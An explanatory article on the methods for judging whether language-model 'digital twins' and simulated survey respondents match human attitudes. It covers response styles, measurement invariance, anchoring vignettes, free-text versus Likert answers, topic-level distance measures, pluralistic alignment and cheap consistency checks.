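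### From tick marks to attitudes

People with the same attitude can choose different points on a scale. Some tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Others favour the ends of the scale or the midpoint. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate that acquiescence has an effect of around 10% among humans.

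These habits differ between populations. *Clusters of cultures* cites research that found more acquiescence in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. Within the United States, several studies found more acquiescence among older, poorer or less educated people, according to *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities*.

*Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons* (Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser, 2024) illustrates the problem with three invented countries and a question about love answered on a nine-point scale. People in countries A and B both answer 6 on average, although people in B feel more love. Their answers match because people in B use the middle of the scale for a wider range of feelings. People in country C feel the same amount of love as those in B but answer 8, because they prefer the ends of the scale.

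Ulitzsch and colleagues then reanalysed a study of 45 countries, which had reported that love becomes more intense as countries develop, but only up to a point. When they allowed for differences in people's tendency to choose extreme answers, the standardised coefficient for this curved relationship shrank from −0.29 to −0.14 and was no longer clearly different from zero. The relationship may still exist, but the original answers are weak evidence for it.

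Measurement invariance means that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. Researchers usually test it in stages:

- Configural invariance requires the same items to belong to the same underlying traits.
- Metric invariance also requires answers to change by the same amount when the trait changes.
- Scalar invariance also requires people with the same level of the trait to give the same answer on average.

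In this invented example, the columns show the average answer at three levels of an attitude.

| Group | Attitude 0 | Attitude 1 | Attitude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Group that agrees more readily | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Group whose answers change less | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

An average answer of 3 corresponds to an attitude of 1 in the reference group, 0 in the second group and 2 in the third. The second group meets the metric condition but not the scalar one, and the third doesn't meet the metric condition. Comparing average attitudes requires scalar invariance, but *A Meeting Report*, on a 2018 OECD conference, notes that formal tests very often reject invariance across countries.

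Digital twins fail at an earlier stage. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* compared human and simulated answers to personality questionnaires. The items often clustered into roughly the same traits, but no comparison in the main test reached metric invariance, which requires each item to be tied to its trait equally strongly in both groups. More than half of the items differed in strength, often with stronger ties among the twins.

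Invariance between two simulated groups is much weaker evidence. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) found configural and metric invariance between simulated men and women, but only limited support for scalar invariance. This shows that the model simulated the two groups similarly, but not that either group answered like real people.

### Anchoring vignettes

Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of imaginary people that reveal how each respondent uses the scale. King, Murray and colleagues introduced them in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004) to correct people's ratings of themselves. One vignette, reproduced in the *mexchn* dataset from China and Mexico, describes Alison, who lacks clean drinking water. She supports an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and looks likely to win.

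Suppose two people each rate their own say in government as 3 out of 5. The first rates Alison's say as 4, and the second rates it as 2. Since Alison's situation is the same for both, the first person feels less influential than Alison and the second feels more so. A simple correction replaces each person's 3 with their position relative to Alison (below, equal or above).

The correction can reverse a finding. People in China rated their political influence higher than people in Mexico rated theirs, but their corrected ratings were lower because they had lower standards for what counts as influence, according to Harvard's *Anchoring Vignettes (II)*. The method assumes that people rate themselves and the imaginary person in the vignette by the same standard, and that everyone understands the vignette the same way. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) warn in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology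 in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* that these assumptions often fail.

An analyst could give the same vignettes to simulated respondents. If their self-ratings match the human ones but their ratings of the vignette characters don't, the two groups probably use the scale differently, and the matching self-ratings don't show that their attitudes match. This check is unnecessary if the aim is only to predict which answers people will choose, because the simulation should then also reproduce how people use the scale.

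### How models use answer scales

Models have their own response styles. *Plausible but Not Valid* measured acquiescence by averaging answers to positively and negatively worded items before reversing any of them. Someone who gives a 4 to both "I enjoy change" and "I dislike change" averages 4, while a consistent person who answers 4 and 2 averages 3. Across 37 models, acquiescence was on average only slightly higher (0.24 standard deviations) than among the human employees. The models differed more in how often they chose the ends of the scale (about 22 percentage points less than the employees) and the midpoint (17 points more). The narrow range of simulated answers may therefore come partly from how models use the scale rather than from the attitudes they simulate.

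In other tests, models' answering habits were less like people's. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which nine models, tested on 2,578 pairs of questions, generally did not show human-like response biases. It also describes a test by Braun, using 37,975 question variations, in which models leaned towards "no" in English, the opposite of acquiescence. Braun had the models classify texts, many of them legal, so the result may not apply to personas answering on a Likert scale.

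A model may also confuse the two ends of a response scale. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) simulated participants in the European Social Survey. On 22 questions, the typical correlation between simulated and real individuals was 0.010 when the prompt gave only a range of numbers, and 0.079 when it also described the two ends in words. Both are far below the study's benchmark of 0.210, based on demographic traits.

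Small changes in wording can change a model's answers. In *Measuring the Machine* (2026), answers to World Values Survey questions sometimes changed with the capitalisation of "God" or the spelling of "organisation", and models preferred "somewhat important" to "moderately important". The models in *Plausible but Not Valid* also answered differently in Lithuanian and English. Average answers to an item differed by 0.26 points between the languages, compared with 0.05 points between two runs in the same language. An attitude that changes with spelling is hard to describe as a value, so an analyst should check that a match still holds when the questions are reworded.

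### From closed to open answers

Surveys give a model answer options, but most real conversations don't. Paul Röttger and colleagues raised this problem in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), which examined a popular 62-statement test that places people on a political map. Models often didn't choose an option unless the prompt forced them to. Their answers then depended on how the prompt forced the choice, and changed when the models could answer freely.

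Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, compared models' ratings with their written responses. They had GPT-4.1 generate 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, for example during a natural disaster, and translated these into seven other languages with Google Translate. Eleven models rated each restriction from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse) and also responded in a paragraph, which GPT-4.1 scored on the same scale. The two formats agreed closely for some models, such as Qwen 2.5 72B, and poorly for others, such as Llama 3.3 70B.

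Four people also judged 20 of the scenarios. No model differed significantly from them on the Likert scale, but nine of the eleven did in free text, mostly by endorsing restrictions more often. With so few people and scenarios, the Likert result is weak evidence of a match, but the free-text result suggests that a closed test can miss differences that would show up in conversation. The models gave their own answers, so the study doesn't show how often this would happen with simulated respondents.

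In *Too Open for Opinion?*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue that simulations should rely more on free text. Fixed options push answers into the researcher's categories and hide unexpected views and the reasons behind an opinion. Two simulated people might both oppose a housing plan, one because of traffic and the other because the homes are too expensive, and a closed question would record the same answer for both. Of 53 simulation studies that Ma and colleagues reviewed, only 11 included any free text, and four relied mainly on it.

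Closed questions are useful because an analyst can compare the answers with real data. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that closed formats are easy to add up and compare, and that few surveys contain matching free-text answers from people. Someone also has to interpret free text. When two people placed 100 of the paragraphs from the human rights study on the five-point scale, they chose the same point only 56% of the time, although they were within one point of each other 95% of the time. Some of the difference between formats could therefore come from the interpretation.

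Closed questions are better for measuring a response distribution, but claims about values also need support from free-text answers. An analyst could ask some human and simulated respondents to explain their choices, then have the same coders categorize both sets of explanations without knowing which are simulated. If the choices match but the reasons don't, the simulation may fail on questions where those reasons lead to different answers.

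### From the average to the topic

A model can have a high average score and still match poorly on one subject. *Mind the Gap* compared five models' next-token probabilities with responses to three Pew Research Center surveys covering 12 Asian countries and territories. The table shows, as percentages, Santurkar and colleagues' similarity score, which is based on the Wasserstein distance.

| Questions | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
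|---|---|---|
| Government and politics | 95.2 | 94.6 |
| Other non-religious questions | 92.8 | 89.5 |
| Demographic questions | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| Religion | 90.2 | 89.9 |

GPT-4o mini scores 95.2 on politics and 90.2 on religion, so its distance from people's answers is twice as large on religion, 9.8% of the maximum compared with 4.8%. If a tenth of a survey's questions were about religion and the rest were about politics, the model's overall score would still be 94.7.

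The study concludes that models represent religious views worse than views on other social issues, but its table supports this only in comparison with politics. GPT-4o mini scored lower on demographic questions than on religious ones, and Gemini scored slightly lower on other non-religious questions than on religious ones. The study's headline scores for "non-religious" questions are the same as those for politics, the best category, so the gap between religion and everything else is probably smaller than it appears. The study also sorted questions crudely, counting a question as religious only if it contained the word "religion" or "religious".

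Other measures gave different results on religious questions. GPT-4o mini's Jensen-Shannon divergence was almost unchanged (0.004 lower), and its Hellinger distance was 0.008 higher. Gemini improved slightly on both. Since these measures ignore the order of the options, errors on religion may have been further from the real answers on the scale, rather than more common. The number of options could also matter, because the Santurkar score divides by the length of the scale.

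Prompting Gemma 3 in Sinhala, a local language, instead of English lowered the Jensen-Shannon measure for Sri Lanka from 0.47 to 0.32. But the Hellinger distance, which usually behaves similarly, fell only from 0.49 to 0.47, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The study's evidence on Indian minorities comes from a separate test, in which models chose the more plausible of a positive and a negative scenario about members of a religious group. GPT-4o mini rated negative scenarios as more plausible for Shia and Sunni Muslims, Jains and Parsis, but positive ones for Hindus, Sikhs and Christians, so the pattern doesn't apply to all minorities. The largest gap, for Shia Muslims, was 28.9 points on the Elo scale. In chess, where the scale is best known, a player rated that much higher wins about 54% of games, so the preference may be slight. The test also doesn't compare the models' choices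 with people's answers, so it measures stereotyping rather than how well the model matches anyone's opinions.

The difficult topics vary between studies. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins did better on social and personality questions than on political ones, but in Morris and Leff's test of 52 new questions, errors were smallest on politics. An analyst should therefore choose the topics before seeing the results and report distances by topic, with the sampling floor for each.

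### From simulating a group to sharing its values

A model can predict what people would say without agreeing with them, just as a pollster can forecast the vote for a party they dislike. The same model can answer as a conservative in one conversation and a socialist in the next. An accurate simulation can also be used against the people it simulates, since a campaign could use one to find the most effective way to mislead them.

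Reward models score possible answers, and developers use those scores to train chatbots, so the scores show more directly what training encourages. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven reward models score every answer option in opinion surveys and turned the scores into distributions. The distributions were closest to the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education. By contrast, *Plausible but Not Valid* cites Santurkar and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5 mainly reflected liberal, college-educated views.

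The two studies tested different models, so they don't prove that a model's answers and its training rewards favour different groups. Part of Yang's result could also come from the artefact that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found with random answers. Still, it would be risky to infer what a model rewards from the group its answers resemble. Yang treats the distributions as exploratory rather than as a standard for models to meet, because opinion questions have no correct answers.

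### Three kinds of pluralism

Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to reflect different values in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). Suppose 60% of a town supports a new housing plan and 40% opposes it:

- A model with Overton pluralism gives one reply that covers all the reasonable positions on the plan. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers acceptable.
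- A model with steerable pluralism argues from a particular perspective, such as a renter's, when a user asks for it.
- A model with distributional pluralism supports the plan in 60% of its replies and opposes it in 40%.

Distances between response distributions measure distributional pluralism and, when the prompt names a group, how well the model can be steered. They are a poor measure of Overton pluralism, because a model that always gives a balanced summary might be scored as choosing the middle option every time, which would put it at a large distance from a divided public.

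A simulation should match the population, because an inaccurate picture of the public is of no use to a pollster. There is also a case for chatbots matching the population. *Mind the Gap* argues that models trained mainly on English text could marginalise other cultures as billions of people come to rely on them. Comparing a chatbot's answers with public opinion can reveal such a bias, even if nobody wants the chatbot to copy every view.

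The case against matching a population's opinions is that the population can be prejudiced or wrong. If 30% of people hold a false belief about vaccines, a chatbot with perfect distributional pluralism would repeat it to 30% of the users who ask. If most people want to restrict a minority's rights, matching them would mean supporting the restriction. Developers would also have to choose whose opinions count, such as those of one country, all users or the whole world.

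These objections are convincing for a chatbot that gives advice, because explaining the main positions is usually more helpful than giving one opinion picked at random from the public's. They don't apply to a simulation that an analyst uses to find out what people think, as long as nobody mistakes its answers for recommendations.

### Checks that need little human data

In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) propose two checks that an organisation can run before paying for a large survey. They tested the checks on a task from fact-checking, in which models rated from 1 to 6 how harmful a claim could be to a particular group. Each model answered as a man, as a woman and as an average person.

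The first check is logical consistency. If men give a claim a 2 and women give it a 4, the average person's rating has to lie between them. The weak version of the test counts how often the average falls within this range. The strong version checks whether one mix of men and women can explain the averages for all claims on a topic. Suppose men, women and the average person rate one claim 2, 4 and 3, and another 3, 5 and 3.2. Both averages pass the weak test, but together they fail the strong one, because the first implies a population that is half men and the second implies one that is 90% men.

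Neumann and colleagues applied these tests to 96 combinations of six models, four divisive topics and four ways of asking for the average opinion. Only 12 combinations passed the weak test when at least 80% of the averages had to be in range, and two passed when the threshold was 90%. Nineteen passed the strong test.

Random variation may explain some of the failures. If a model's expected rating is the same for men, women and the average person, small random differences will put the average person's rating between the other two only about a third of the time. Such a model would usually fail the weak test even though its answers are consistent. An analyst should therefore accept ratings for the average person that are only slightly out of range.

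The second check compares the simulated gap between women and men with what experts expect, which is a gap on abortion but none on harmless claims such as "A circle is round". None of the nine models passed both parts. GPT-4 showed almost no gap on either, while an early version of GPT-3.5 showed a gap of 3.42 points on abortion and 0.45 on the harmless claims. Some failures were trivial, though. GPT-4.1's gap of 0.12 on the harmless claims was statistically significant but too small to matter for most purposes, so it would be better to test whether the gap falls within an equivalence margin.

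In a small human survey, women rated claims about abortion about 1.8 points more harmful than men did. The early GPT-3.5 model roughly doubled this gap, while GPT-4.1 reduced it to 0.43 points and GPT-5 mini showed no significant gap. More generally, the GPT-3.5 models tended to exaggerate differences on less divisive topics, and the other models tended to shrink them on divisive ones.

Improving a model's results on one check could worsen its results on the other. Training GPT-3.5 further on human ratings of 40 claims made it pass the second check on every topic, but it passed the strong consistency test on only a quarter of them. A model can also pass both checks and still be wrong, for example if every rating is one point too high. So the checks are useful for rejecting a simulation early, but passing them isn't enough to approve it.

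### The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework

*The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, from the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, tests models' predictions against existing human answers. The answers come from the project's Global Dialogues, in which thousands of people around the world give their views on the future of AI. A model receives a description of a group, such as urban American women aged 18 to 25, and the group's real answers to several questions, which might include how many find emotional bonds with pets acceptable. The model then predicts what percentage of the group chose each option on a new question, for example about bonds with chatbots.

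The framework scores how accurate the predictions are, whether they improve when the model receives more information about the group, and whether they are equally good for all groups. The project plans a leaderboard, but its description of the framework includes no model results and doesn't name the distance measure.

Because the model predicts percentages directly, a good score would show that it estimates well, but not that it simulates realistic individuals. Sampling error alone causes larger mismatches in small groups, so the framework would have to allow for this before comparing them with large ones. A simple baseline would also help, such as repeating the group's answers to the most similar question in the prompt. If a model can't do better than that, its score reflects the human data in the prompt rather than any other information about the group.
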